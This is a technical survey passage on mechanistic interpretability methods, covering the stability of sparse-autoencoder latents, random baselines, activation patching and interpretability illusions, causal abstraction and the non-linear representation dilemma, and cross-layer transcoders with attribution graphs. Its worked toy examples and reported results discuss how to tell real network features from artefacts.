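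Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than interpretability scores do. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random parameters, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although individual latents could still have high interpretability scores. Stability is therefore partly evidence about what a network has learned, which an interpretability score alone is not.

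### Dictionaries that are partly random

Another control randomizes the dictionary instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in three ways. They froze the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest, froze the encoder's directions instead, or let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. They trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with ordinary ones.

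| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Scores like these cannot show that a dictionary has found the network's features. But the baselines are only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when to use each latent, and interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active. With the looser constraint, a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can move far enough to have a cosine of 0.6 with it. The similar scores could therefore mean either that these measures reward partial success or that they reward even complete failure.

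Retraining would probably detect these baselines, because their latents would differ between seeds. Suppose two runs with different seeds each move a latent as far as the constraint allows towards the same feature. Each latent has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature and is otherwise mostly its own random starting direction, so the cosine between the two latents is only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. This is below the usual threshold of 0.7, even though both latents learned from the same feature.

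Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE, which averages the limit on active latents over a batch of inputs, explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 features. A dictionary can evidently describe activations fairly well while missing almost all the features that make them up. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features in the same test. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most common features.

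### Latents as statistical estimates

Gerasimov and colleagues call their random-network test a "dead-salmon" control, after an experiment in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The analysis found apparent brain activity because it tested thousands of points without correcting for the number of tests. Searching a dictionary for a latent related to deception carries the same risk. Even if none of 16,384 latents is related to deception, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will pick out about 819 of them.

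Treating a latent as a statistical estimate means asking how it would vary if the procedure were repeated, and how often the procedure would find something where nothing exists. A few runs can't answer the first question reliably. A latent that reappears in half of all runs has a 25% chance of appearing in both of two further runs and a 25% chance of appearing in neither, so with three seeds it could easily look stable or unstable. With Gerasimov and colleagues' 95 further runs, the standard error of its estimated probability of reappearing is only about 5 percentage points.

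To control errors about which latents go with a property, statisticians can use *knockoffs*. For each latent, they construct an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents, without looking at the property. They then check how often a copy predicts the property better than the original. If 100 latents clearly outperform their copies and 10 copies outperform their latents by a similar margin, about 10 of the 100 are probably false discoveries. A latent that passes this test may still be an arbitrary choice from many possible dictionaries.

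### Several circuits in one network

Other constructs besides dictionaries have rivals. Song and colleagues cite evidence that incompatible mechanistic explanations of the same behaviour can coexist, and in a small network we can count these explanations.

One example is a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1. Its hidden layer has two identical units that are active when at least one bit is 1, and two identical units that are active when both are. The network outputs 1 if more units of the first kind are active than of the second. A circuit is a subset of the hidden units that gives the right output for every input when we set the others to zero. Of the 16 subsets, 7 are circuits, and 4 of those have only two units. Each of these four is a real part of the network and reproduces its behaviour, but none includes every unit that is active when the whole network runs.

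Even a single circuit with one "at least one" unit and one "both" unit can have more than one interpretation. We could say that it checks for "at least one, but not both", or that it counts the ones in the input, stores the count as the number of active units, and outputs 1 if the count is one. Both algorithms fit every hidden state that an input can produce. To tell them apart, we have to create a state that no input produces, with the "both" unit active and the "at least one" unit inactive. The counting algorithm then predicts an output of 1, but the network outputs 0. This test works only because we fixed in advance how the count maps onto the units. With a more flexible map, the counting algorithm might fit this state too.

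### What instability can mean

A latent that fails to reappear might be an artefact, one of several valid descriptions, or a fragment of a larger unit. People often conclude that it was an artefact, but the three explanations have different consequences, and different results support them.

| Conclusion | What would support it | The clearest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| The latent is an artefact | It disappears with a new seed, and nothing in the network's behaviour depends on it | Directions that stay close to a random starting point |
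| It is one of several valid descriptions | Other dictionaries replace it and do equally well at reconstruction and prediction | Large and small dictionaries that carve up the same information |
| The unit should be larger | Individual latents change between runs, but the space they span does not | The 20 artificial features in a plane |

The percentage of latents that two runs share does not show why the other latents differ. If 42% are shared, the rest could be noise, or they could come from well-defined planes that each run divides up differently. In the second case, a researcher should stop explaining behaviour by single latents but could safely use the planes. If several descriptions are valid, she can keep using single latents, provided she does not claim that hers are the only valid ones.

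Song and colleagues' test with 160 latents and Gerasimov and colleagues' test with a plane show that results can be unstable even when the underlying structure is real. But researchers have to show in each case that an orphan is another valid description rather than assume it, especially since many unstable latents in GPT-2 make little difference to its predictions.

### Why a stable latent can still be wrong

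Stability across retraining is evidence only that a result does not depend on the random starting point. Every run shares the same objective, architecture and inputs, so retraining repeats any error that comes from these. For example, the network that stores two bits, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $a$ never computes whether both bits are 1. But if the dictionary has a latent to spare, the standard objective favours using it to represent "both bits are 1", so a search for the best dictionary would keep finding this latent.

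Correlated features cause the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two true features always occur together, an objective that rewards only reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. If they also always have the same strength, their sum is a single direction in the data, and every seed could find that direction, producing a latent that is stable across seeds but matches neither feature.

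Song and colleagues found that consistency between runs tracked recovery of the true features in their artificial data, and they propose using it as a stand-in when the true features are unknown. But they built those data as sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure SAEs assume. If a network stores some variables in another form, SAEs from different runs could all learn the same approximation. BatchTopK was among the most consistent SAE types in Song and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, yet it recovered almost none of the true features in the simpler of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests. These were different experiments, and the BatchTopK dictionaries in the second may not have been consistent between runs, but success on one measure does not guarantee success on the other.

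Even a stable latent that matches a real direction may have no role in the computation, because information that later layers ignore can produce a latent in every run. Lim and colleagues' matched latents were active on the same tokens, so they respond to the same inputs. Lim and colleagues say that testing whether the latents also have the same effects requires intervening on them.

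## Intervention experiments: whether the network uses what was found

Researchers test whether a network uses a direction, a latent or a whole component by changing it during a run and comparing the output with that of an ordinary run.

### Ablation, patching and steering

In *ablation*, the researcher removes the value at a chosen site by replacing it with zero, the site's average value, or the site's value on a randomly chosen input. The later layers then compute from the altered state. None of these replacements is neutral. For example, in the two-bit network, which outputs $a$ and ignores $b$, the average of $a$ is 0.5, so replacing $a$ with its average puts the network in a state that no real input produces.

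*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one that the network computes on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a typical example. The researcher runs a language model on a *source* prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activation of one component. She then inserts that activation while running the model on a *base* prompt, "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

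One can also patch along a single direction $v$ of length one and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction, $h' = h + \alpha w$, where the researcher chooses $\alpha$. Patching, by contrast, uses only values that the direction takes when the network runs, but combining the patched direction with the unpatched remainder may still give an activation that the network never produces. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that patching results vary with how researchers alter the prompt and score the output.

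### Changing one latent and nothing else

An SAE rebuilds an activation as $c + Dz$. To test a latent, a researcher changes its coefficient, which turns $z$ into $z'$. She could then give the network $c + Dz'$, but SAEs reconstruct imperfectly, so this would also delete the reconstruction error $e = h - (c + Dz)$. A change in the output might then come from the lost error and not from the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to add the error back:

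$$h' = c + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z).$$

Suppose $h = (3, 4)$, the offset $c$ is zero, and the dictionary has one latent for each coordinate. A sparsity penalty tends to shrink coefficients, so the SAE might rebuild the activation as $(2.5, 4)$, with an error of $(0.5, 0)$. If the researcher switches off the second latent and discards the error, the network receives $(2.5, 0)$, and both coordinates have changed. If she keeps the error, the network receives $(3, 0)$, and only the second coordinate has changed.

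Keeping the error is a problem when the SAE underestimates the latent being tested. In this example, switching off the first latent leaves $(0.5, 4)$, so a sixth of the quantity she meant to remove is still there. If the output does not change, that remainder could be the reason.

Lamsiyah and colleagues list further controls. The researcher can make an edit of the same size in another direction, to check whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. She can also set the latent to values it takes on real inputs, and measure behaviours that the edit should not change.

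### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The paper's example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets the model to comply with such a request.

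| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from the layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The edit affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
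| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, what change would have produced a refusal? | The edit would have worked on this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues use the ladder to show how often claims go beyond the evidence. A low reconstruction error is associational evidence that a sparse description exists, but people treat it as evidence that the network contains the particular concepts in that description. A written explanation that predicts when a latent is active is also associational. Ablating a circuit is an intervention, and it supports a claim about that ablation on those prompts. It does not rule out other circuits that would have given the same result, as in the small network with four interchangeable two-unit circuits.

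Researchers can test some counterfactual claims about a network directly, so the view that such claims are largely unverifiable without special data seems too pessimistic for these cases. A researcher can run a network on the same prompt twice, with and without an edit, and keep every source of randomness fixed, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo on the same day. Comparing the two runs shows the effect of a particular change to a particular activation. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To find out what the model would have done *if it had recognized the request as harmful*, the researcher has to know which edit produces that recognition and nothing else, and rerunning the prompt does not identify that edit.

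Joshi and colleagues approach this difficulty through *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence determines its value, but the evidence usually fits a set of hypotheses, called an equivalence class. They compare an interpreter to someone with two iron filings, one of them magnetized, who can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them but can with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no experiment using only those data can separate a sentiment direction from a topic direction. Interventions help because they create cases that the data lack, though these cases can also lead to wrong conclusions.

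### An effect through a route that the network never used

A network can represent a concept without using it. For example, a network could have a hidden state $(h_1, h_2)$ whose first unit is $+1$ if the concept is present and $-1$ if it is absent, but no other part of the network uses that unit. The second unit is the network's output, and it is 0 on every input.

A researcher patches from a source with the concept, $(1, 0)$, into a base without it, $(-1, 0)$. She patches each unit separately, then both together, and then the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source's component along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the base's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$, so patching along $v$ adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to the base.

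| Target of the patch | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 |
| $h_1$ alone | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |
| $h_2$ alone | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 |
| The whole state | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1 |

Only the last patch has an effect. The reverse patch, into a base with the concept from a source without it, moves the output to $-1$. No input produces the state $(0, 1)$, and the concept makes no difference to the output when the network runs normally. Yet by the usual standard, the researcher has found the direction that carries the concept to the output.

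Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*. The direction combines a *disconnected* part, which varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, with a *dormant* part, which could affect the output but doesn't vary unless patched. The variation in the disconnected part determines the size of the patch, and the patch then changes the output by moving the dormant part.

They found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the *indirect object identification* task. In a typical example, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then names John again as the giver of a present, and breaks off just before the name of the recipient. The model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that heads in later layers read it and copy the other name. The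 MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction carrying this position with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. They searched once in the MLP's hidden activations and once in the residual stream. They also patched only the part of each direction that the network could read. In the MLP, this was the part that its output weights respond to, and in the residual stream, it was the part that the main name-copying heads read.

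| Target of the patch | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

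The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two names, and it normally gives odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right one. A 46.7% fall would reduce the odds to about 6.5 to 1, and a fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name. In the MLP rows, as in the two-unit network, patching along one direction has a substantial effect, while patching the whole activation has almost none. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when it is reduced to its readable part.

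MLPs can have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 hidden units, and its output weights compress them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP between two components that pass information along the residual stream.

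The argument also explains why ROME, a method that changes a model's answers about a subject with a small edit to one layer's weights, works even on layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that it can succeed by activating a dormant route. This may not matter to people who only want to change the model's answer, but a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

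### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the inventors of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as an ordinary result of how networks spread information over many units. The activations that inputs produce nearly always vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction may have a disconnected part.

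Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. Patching $h_3$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. But when Wu and colleagues patched only the part of the $h_3$ direction that the output weights can read, the output was only 1.8, so the test for illusions wrongly rejected $h_3$.

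This result depends on the length of the readable part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. A patch along a direction normally requires a vector of length one, but Wu and colleagues left this one at about 0.45. If we scale it to length one, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. The supposedly illusory direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also passes, because this network's output weights read only one direction and both candidates overlap with it. So the example shows that the test can accept bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

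Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. They think a patch that changes only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, has failed to find anything, and they report a figure of around 85% in their own work on a larger model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the model's preference, because several components usually share a task and three with effects of this size would together change the answer. Their experiments on facts are a better response to the objection, because the trained directions often did change the answer there, and the effect disappeared when the team patched only the readable part or the whole MLP activation.

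The same network also has more than one correct description. In the two-unit network, let $u = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$. The output is $(u + w)/\sqrt{2}$, and $w = -u$ on every input. We could therefore say that the network sends the concept to its output twice, with opposite signs, and that patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes one copy so that the two no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation that would exclude this description. They find it implausible for real models, because it would be a strange coincidence if strong signals cancelled almost exactly in MLP after MLP, even with random weights.

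But we can answer the question about use without choosing between the descriptions. Under either one, the two-unit network outputs 0 whether or not the concept is present. The network does not use the information when it runs as usual, and the successful patch shows only that it could be made to use it. The dispute is partly about a word, and it has not stopped the two sides from working together. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

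### Components that are used but do not seem to matter

An ablation can also have no effect even though the network relies on the component. Suppose that two units, $p$ and $q$, each hold a copy of $a$, and the network outputs 1 if either is 1. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output. A researcher who tests one component at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, although removing both makes the output 0 on every input.

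Sometimes the second component becomes active only when the first one fails. Let $p = a$ as before, but let $q$ equal $a$ when $p$ is 0 and equal 0 otherwise, and let the output be $p + q$. On an ordinary input with $a = 1$, $q$ is 0 and the whole output comes from $p$. If the researcher sets $p$ to 0, $q$ becomes 1 and the output stays the same. Interpretability researchers call this *self-repair*. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that later components of language models partly compensate for missing attention heads, by an amount that varies between inputs. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 includes backup heads that do much the same job as the name-copying heads.

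In both the subspace illusion and self-repair, the intervention activates something that is dormant in an ordinary run. In the subspace illusion, this makes a direction seem to have a role it doesn't have, while in self-repair it hides a component's actual role.

Researchers can detect self-repair by removing $p$ while holding $q$ at its ordinary value of 0, which makes the output fall to 0. This doesn't work when both copies are active from the start, because the ordinary value of $q$ is then 1, which is enough by itself to produce the output. Researchers then have to remove several components together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs.

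Redundancy also makes it harder to say what "used" means. If the network's output depends on neither copy alone, one might say that the network uses neither or that it uses both. Philosophers call this overdetermination, as when two people throw stones and either stone would have broken the window. The most informative answer describes both copies and the rule for combining them, which requires a hypothesis about several components at once.

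### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a way to state and test such hypotheses. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use it to define when a simple, understandable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network's known but unreadable details.

The comparison needs an *alignment* between the two. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines it, an alignment divides the network's variables into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for leftovers. For each block it also gives a rule that converts the block's values into values of the algorithm's variable. Together these rules form a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and they determine which intervention $\omega(i)$ on the algorithm corresponds to an intervention $i$ on the network. The algorithm $A$ is then an abstraction of the network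 $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every permitted intervention $i$,

$$\tau\bigl(N_i(x)\bigr) = A_{\omega(i)}(x).$$

That is, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm. This equation lets an experiment check both clauses of the mapping requirement. Fidelity is a limiting case. Geiger and colleagues treat LIME's fidelity as approximate abstraction by a model with only an input and an output.

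Researchers usually check the equation with *interchange interventions*, which patch the algorithm and the network in parallel. Suppose that a network receives two pairs of colours and must answer yes if the colours match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm computes $L$, whether the first two colours are equal, and $R$, whether the last two are, and then compares $L$ with $R$.

- Base: red, red, blue, blue. Both pairs match, so the answer is yes.
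- Source: red, green, blue, blue. The first pair does not match, so $L$ is false.
- Interchange: run the algorithm on the base with $L$ taken from the source. Now $L$ is false and $R$ is true, so the answer becomes no.

The researcher then runs the network on the base input, but replaces the part of the activation that she believes holds $L$ with its value from the source input. If the network's answer also becomes no, the pair counts as a success. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of successes over many pairs. This is a harder test than fidelity because the algorithm has to predict the result of a change that need not correspond to any real input.

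The network may not keep $L$ in a separate set of neurons, so researchers first apply an invertible function $\phi$ to the activation, exchange some of the new coordinates, and undo $\phi$ before the network continues. In distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is normally a rotation, which training adjusts until the patched network agrees with the algorithm as often as possible. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be a rotation, or even linear.

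### If the map may be anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without that restriction, and under certain assumptions, a network that performs a task matches *every* algorithm for the task.

The two-bit network has four possible inputs, each with its own hidden vector $(a, b)$. A four-row lookup table can assign 0 or 1 to each vector in any combination, so it can be built to read any of $2^4 = 16$ Boolean variables from the hidden state, including "both bits are 1" and "exactly one bit is 1". Of these 16, the network computes only $a$ and $b$.

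Interchange interventions also require that the network's output change correctly when a variable does, which sounds much harder to fake. But take an absurd algorithm for the same task. It first computes $V$, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Then it compares $V$ with $b$ and outputs 1 if they differ. This always gives $a$, by a pointless detour. Now let $\phi$ relabel the four states so that the first coordinate is $V$ and the second is still $b$:

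| State $(a, b)$ | Relabelled state $(V, b)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (1, 0), the source has $V = 1$, so the patched state is $(V, b) = (1, 1)$. Undoing the relabelling gives $(a, b) = (0, 1)$, and the network outputs 0. The algorithm also outputs 0, because $V$ and $b$ are equal. The network and the algorithm agree for all 16 combinations of base and source, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the network only copies $a$ and never computes $V$.

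The relabelling does the extra computation. To set $V$ to 1, the researcher has to check $b$ in the base and choose $a$ accordingly. No rotation could do this, because no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates the states where exactly one bit is 1 from the others.

In this example, every patched state is one that some input produces. In general, patching leads to new states, and the proof by Sutter and colleagues has to make sure that these give the right output as well. It relies on five assumptions:

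- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some activation leads to it.
- The network is large enough to place the algorithm's variables in an order that fits its own layers.
- The network solves the task.

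The proof relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. Inputs stay distinct, so $\phi$ can treat each one separately, and every output is reachable, so $\phi$ can send each patched state to an activation that produces the algorithm's output. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for untrained transformers with unlimited numerical precision. The third can fail in theory, since a narrow final layer may be unable to make every word the top choice, but language models seem able to produce all their words in practice. The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that solve the same task as the network.

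The theorem also shows only that a suitable $\phi$ exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one, using reversible neural networks of various sizes as maps. On the matching-pairs task, with vectors in place of colours, a rotation did much worse on the third layer of a small network than on earlier layers, which suggests that the equalities are no longer separately available there. With the nonlinear map, this difference disappeared, and a network with random weights reached over 80%.

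They then tried the task with Mary and John on Pythia models, using an algorithm with one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but the nonlinear map aligned them with the algorithm anyway. The accuracy was 100% on *untrained* models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem, since such models do not solve the task and the map had apparently learned to solve it instead.

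However, the nonlinear map stayed near 50% on an algorithm for the matching-pairs task that just copies the first input, although further experiments suggested that a larger map would have succeeded. The map for the task with Mary and John also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not used in training.

### What could justify a simpler map?

If unrestricted maps make causal abstraction trivial, researchers need a reason for the restriction they choose. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma* and compare it with the older argument about how powerful a probe should be. A linear map may miss variables the network uses, while a flexible one may supply variables the network lacks.

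Researchers usually use rotations because of the hypothesis that networks store information along directions. Some evidence supports this hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to hold a causal variable in nonlinear form. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store such variables nonlinearly, and the lack of known examples in language models is weak evidence if researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

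A better reason to use simple maps, which also applies to probes, is that a map should be no more powerful than the way later layers read the activation. In a transformer, later layers read it by taking weighted sums after some rescaling. If only a deep reversible network can recover a variable, the variable is not available to them until some part of the model has done comparable computation. This supports simple maps for claims about what the next step of the computation uses, without assuming that all information is stored in a form that simple maps can read. It does not rule out all nonlinear maps, because several later layers together can compute a complicated function.

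Researchers can also restrict what the edit may do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* connects the choice of map with which operations on the network may count as evidence for a claim about what it implements. With the absurd algorithm, the edit to $V$ had to depend on $b$. A patch along a fixed direction always moves the activation along the same line, whatever the rest of the state contains, so it is much less able to perform the computation attributed to the network. The edits that changed the Othello board were convincing for the same reason, since they used fixed directions.

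Researchers can also test whether a map generalizes, which doesn't require them to decide in advance how networks store information. A map that works only for the names in its training data has probably memorized how to produce the right outputs. Testing on new names would have shown that the perfect score on untrained models was misleading. But a network with only four possible inputs has no new cases to test, and a sufficiently good map might learn to solve the task in general. Researchers can therefore repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network and discount the result if the accuracy is just as high. Rotations did well by this standard on Pythia, since their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read this as support for linear storage, but they admit that they cannot justify the inference formally.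 They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions does not prevent spurious effects. In the two-unit network, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and patching along it produced an effect through a route that the network never used. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives more general conditions under which linear maps link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a variable. In its experiments, rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more expressive maps. A more flexible linear map was more likely to find spurious pathways, including one in which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper recommends using expressive maps where simple ones fail,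 but checking each apparent pathway.

To check a pathway, researchers have to examine what happens along it on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues did this for the direction they found in GPT-2's residual stream, and showed that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. They also used the name-copying heads alone to calculate the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. This calculated direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the trained direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Even without patching, therefore, components known to produce information about the name's position write it to this direction, and components known to use that information read it from there.

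## Substitution experiments: how closely surrogate models follow the network

In a substitution experiment, a surrogate replaces a component or the whole network, whereas patching changes one activation and lets the network's own components compute the rest. Researchers can then compare the surrogate with the original on ordinary inputs, on unusual inputs, and after making the same change inside both. A surrogate can match the original on ordinary inputs but fail the other two comparisons, as "output $b$" did for the two-bit network.

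### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate can fail on new inputs even if it keeps nearly all of the original network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, using 20 types of bracket. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket still open. An attention head does this by comparing a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's keys and queries by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most.

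With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still almost always right. The directions that vary most seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth is odd or even. These facts are enough for easy cases, but the network relies on finer distinctions for harder ones.

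In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues put all of the head's attention on its top-scoring position instead of letting it spread over several. The simplified model matched the original on new structures but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75% right. Someone who studied this surrogate would have overestimated how well the network generalizes.

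In a second experiment, networks trained on Java completed computer code. The simplified models agreed with them less often on other programming languages than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one particular head, agreement on these names fell to 75% in Java and to 61% in the other languages. But deeper nesting in Java code produced no visible gap, possibly because real code offers other clues to the right bracket.

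Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified one component at a time, but the explanation they favour could apply much more widely. A feature can strongly affect a network's behaviour and still account for little of the variation in its activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives the example of a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Two directions were enough to preserve the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

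### Replacing a language model's MLPs

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and easy to interpret as SAEs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method at Anthropic and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

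They used *cross-layer transcoders*. An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP of a single layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $h^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of the MLP there, then

$$z^\ell = \sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h^\ell\bigr), \qquad y^\ell \approx \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} z^k.$$

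The function $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the research model with the transcoder. The best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on easy tokens, but the test also left out the original's mistakes, which may be harder for a surrogate to reproduce. The models disagree partly because errors accumulate. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its later layers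 receive activations altered by earlier errors.

### What the researchers hold fixed

A model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the factors by which it rescales its activations, and keep both fixed. They also add back, as a constant, the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

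The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence for the latents. Even if every latent were useless, the outputs would still match, because the corrections would contain the whole of every MLP's output. A better measure is how much of the influence on the output comes from the corrections. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence back to the words of the prompt through cross-layer latents, compared with 37% when each layer had its own transcoder.

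### Reading an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active latents, the possible next tokens, and *error nodes*, which stand for the corrections. An arrow runs from a source $s$ to a target $t$ with the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the value of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If a latent has the value 2 and the connection has strength 0.5, it adds 1 to the target's input. Because the attention patterns and rescaling are fixed, a latent's total input is just the sum of its incoming arrows. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace a path back beyond them.

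A graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use an algorithm to remove the less influential nodes, which typically keeps a tenth of all nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. They then group latents with similar roles by hand.

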